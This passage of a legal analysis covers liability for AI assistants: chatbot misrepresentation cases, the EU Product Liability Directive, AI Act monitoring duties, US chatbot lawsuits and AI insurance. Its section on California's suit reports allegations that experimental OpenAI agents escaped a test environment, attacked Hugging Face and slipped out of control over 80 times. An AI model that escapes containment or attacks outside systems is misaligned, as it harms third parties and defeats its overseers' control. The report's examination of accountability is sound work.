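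The ruling is a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its side poorly. The conversation took place a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and the ruling doesn't establish whether the chatbot used a generative model. But Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, so if the refund assistant misled a customer, that customer could make the same argument.

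A US court gave more weight to warnings in Walters v. OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings and other signs meant that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. The judge also found no proof of negligence, given OpenAI's work to reduce such errors and its warnings about them.

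Unlike the journalist in that case, Moffatt believed the chatbot's answer and bought two tickets. An airline would also have more trouble arguing, as OpenAI did, that users should have known not to believe the answer, because the airline offers its assistant as a source on its own refund policy.

### Promises between companies

Depending on the contract, the airline may be able to recover its loss from the vendor that sold it the assistant or from the model's developer. Suppliers often try to avoid this liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses caused by an AI agent.

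Even a clear promise can be hard to enforce. Suppose the vendor guarantees that 97% of rulings will be right, and the airline finds 12 wrong rulings in 300, which is 96% accuracy. An assistant that was exactly 97% accurate would do at least this badly about 20% of the time, so the vendor can blame chance. With 40 wrong rulings in 1,000, also 96% accuracy, that probability falls to about 4%. The contract should therefore state the percentage, the sample size, how the questions are chosen and who decides the right answers. It should also give the airline access to the vendor's test records if a customer sues.

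### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules on products that injure people with stricter ones. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it was careful, so a good test record is not a defence in itself.

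The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product. According to its recitals (the introductory notes that explain a European law), this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. The rules do not cover free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

Moffatt couldn't have used this law. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. Lost money, privacy breaches and discrimination don't count by themselves, so a claim over a refund that is €30 too low still falls under contract, negligence or misrepresentation law.

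The rules matter more for an application like the one at Changi General Hospital, which recommends when a patient should return after a colonoscopy. Suppose a private hospital in the EU uses a similar application, it overlooks a large polyp mentioned in the report, and the patient returns years too late with cancer. If the hospital built the application for its own use, the Directive treats the hospital as the manufacturer. The same applies to a company that puts its own name on software it bought.

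The patient could also claim from the developer of the model, as the manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the model made the application defective. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the application's design or from the hospital's instructions. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and they then divide it between themselves. A trace of each step would be important evidence in that dispute, because it might show whether the model misread the report or never received the page with the polyp's size.

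The recitals exclude information, such as e-books and media files, from what counts as a product, which could hinder claims about chatbots. A supplier could argue that a wrong answer is only information. The patient could reply that the error arose from running the software, which is a product, and that under the recitals designers are expected to prevent hazardous behaviour. The reply seems stronger for an application that calculates a date than for one that writes general health advice, but the courts will have to decide where the exclusion applies.

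### Foreseeable use and warnings

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its intended users and its reasonably foreseeable uses. Under the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's mistake during a lapse in concentration.

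Suppose a passenger with a peanut allergy asks the refund assistant whether the onboard meal is safe. The assistant says yes, and the passenger becomes seriously ill. The airline's statement of intended use covers only refunds, but passengers will obviously ask other questions in a chat window on its website. The recitals add that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The manufacturer also can't exclude this liability in its terms and conditions.

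A notice that the assistant handles only refunds would therefore be a weak defence. Passing every allergy question to staff would be a much better one, because then the assistant wouldn't give the dangerous answer. Testers should look for questions outside the intended use that could lead to an injury, even if they leave those questions out of the accuracy score.

The airline couldn't avoid liability by proving that the model's behaviour was unexpected, either. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, but the standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the manufacturer knew. Passing 300 test cases would fall far short of proving that the defect was undiscoverable.

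### What a company has to disclose

Patients and passengers can't usually inspect the software that harmed them. The Directive deals with this in several steps:

1. The injured person presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets.
2. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
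3. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company can challenge each presumption. According to the recitals, someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how its characteristics make the case hard to prove. The company may have to compile a new document from its existing evidence. The hospital, for instance, might have to produce a readable account of the application's versions, test results and known faults, because a judge would understand little from a folder of raw logs.

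Records can matter for years because an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to sue usually ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A hospital that deleted everything after six months, the AI Act's usual minimum for keeping logs, could receive a claim years later and have no evidence to challenge a presumption. Privacy law limits how long the hospital can keep patients' details, but it can keep test results, version histories and anonymised records of failures for longer.

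### Updates after release

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. That defence is no longer available for defects caused by software or missing safety updates if the manufacturer can still supply updates. The Directive doesn't require manufacturers to issue updates, but they can be liable if someone is hurt because a safety update was missing.

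A manufacturer's control also includes changes that it allows others to make. If the hospital rents its model and the developer updates it, the hospital may be liable for defects that the update introduces. Liability is less clear if the developer doesn't announce the update, since the hospital can't have agreed to it. However, under the recitals, a component is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer presents it as part of the product, which probably covers a rented model inside a hospital's application. Fixing the model version and rerunning the tests after each change would reduce this risk.

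Some updates legally turn software into a new product. Unless safety rules set a different threshold, this happens when a change alters the software's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The ten-year period then starts again. An assistant that the airline launched in November 2026 could probably come under the new rules this way if, for instance, the airline later let it give passengers medical advice.

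Under the Directive, releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, which removes one reason to delay repairs.

### Which countries are ready

EU countries must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Northern Ireland must do the same, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no public progress.

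Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, later announced a vote in the German Bundestag for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that parliament had passed the new product liability law that week. The law applies to apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria will probably be late, because its government still hadn't put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

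A directive doesn't generally bind private companies until a country passes its own law, so an injured person's rights may depend for a while on which country's law applies. Once passed, the national laws will also differ. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have also dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which could make the rule easier for claimants to use. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the Directive allows this, but they are lawyers writing for companies that defend such claims, so they have a reason to prefer the narrower reading.

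### Monitoring duties under the AI Act

The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start in December 2027 and will cover suppliers as well as deployers. Suppliers will have to run a post-market monitoring system, which collects and analyses data on how the product performs throughout its life, and report serious incidents to the authorities. White & Case gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules.

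Breaking these rules could help an injured person win a claim. Under the recitals to the Product Liability Directive, for example, a court should presume that a product is defective if it lacks the logging functions that the law requires.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault but later withdrew it, so national law still governs those claims. In an interview with Jahangir (2026) for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this leaves and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing the rules back.

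### US cases about chatbots

In the US, people have sued chatbot companies mainly for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. One of the first important rulings came in Garcia v. Character Technologies, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company's Character.AI app was unsafe for children and lacked adequate warnings. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

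Raine v. OpenAI, filed in August 2025, shows how a company's monitoring records can be used as evidence against it. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI cut the safety testing of GPT-4o to a week to release the model before a competitor's. They also allege that the company's own system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, but that nothing stopped the conversations. If that is right, OpenAI could detect the danger and would find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

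OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that the teenager had misused ChatGPT, since its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The parents' allegations and OpenAI's defence are both untested, but they show that a ban in the terms of use is weaker protection if the company's own logs record people regularly breaking it.

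The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor their products for harm to children, and what they tell users and parents about the risks. The FTC can conduct this type of study without a law enforcement purpose, and it isn't accusing the companies of breaking the law by issuing the orders. However, their answers could reveal whether they had test results that they didn't act on.

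### California's suit against OpenAI

California's case is about harm that arose during testing. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. On 16 November, the state sued, as reported in ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that:

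- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, after leaving out or removing the safeguards it uses in public releases;
- it ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped from the test environment;
- it broke its own internal policies and misled the public by describing its monitoring and test environments as secure;
- it admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

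California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, a claim about conduct that endangers the community. The state therefore doesn't have to prove that a product injured a particular customer. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. The complaint will naturally present OpenAI's conduct in the worst light, and a court has yet to examine most of its allegations.

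The allegation about misleading statements matters to companies far smaller than OpenAI. Suppose the airline writes on its website that staff review the assistant's answers every day, and then cuts the reviews to once a month. A regulator could use that statement against the airline, even if it was true when written in November 2026. The airline should check its public claims about testing whenever it changes its procedures.

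### Whether it is safer not to write things down

Some companies may conclude that they should test less, or at least keep fewer records. A report that calls the assistant unreliable for infants' tickets could be the most damaging document in a trial. In the US, a company that knew of a danger and disregarded it may have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation.

A company without records has trouble proving that it took care, as Air Canada found with its tariff. In the EU, a court presumes a defect if the company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose. Some legal advice is confidential, but a company can't make an error rate confidential just by sending it to a lawyer. People outside the company can also have evidence of a fault, as Moffatt did with his screenshot of the chatbot's answer.

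The airline is in the worst position if it finds a fault and does nothing. For each serious fault, it should record when staff found it, how many people it could affect, what the team decided and why, and whether a later test showed that the repair worked. The team might leave a fault for now because, for example, a handover would cost €2 and prevent an expected loss of only €1.80. A court might disagree with that decision, but the record would be evidence that the team had made one.

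### What insurers exclude and cover

The airline's ordinary liability insurance may not cover the assistant. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broader form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A narrower form, CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for management and professional liability policies that extends to any actual or alleged use of AI.

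Because the exclusions are optional, two airlines with similar policies may have very different cover. A wrong refund also causes no injury or property damage, so a general liability policy may not pay for it even without an exclusion. The airline would more likely need cover for professional or technology errors.

Other insurers sell policies for AI failures, and these depend on testing. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and examines how well each system works before insuring it. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay if a system's performance drops below its initial level. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. It assesses each system before offering cover, because the insurer has to know the initial level and how likely the system is to get worse.

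To claim under such a policy, the airline would need to prove that the system's accuracy fell. To show a drop from 95% to 85%, it would need to review about 140 conversations before the change and 140 after it, according to the formula for comparing two failure rates. Its staff could do this in less than two days. A policy that pays only for a decline wouldn't cover the 5% of answers that were wrong from the start.
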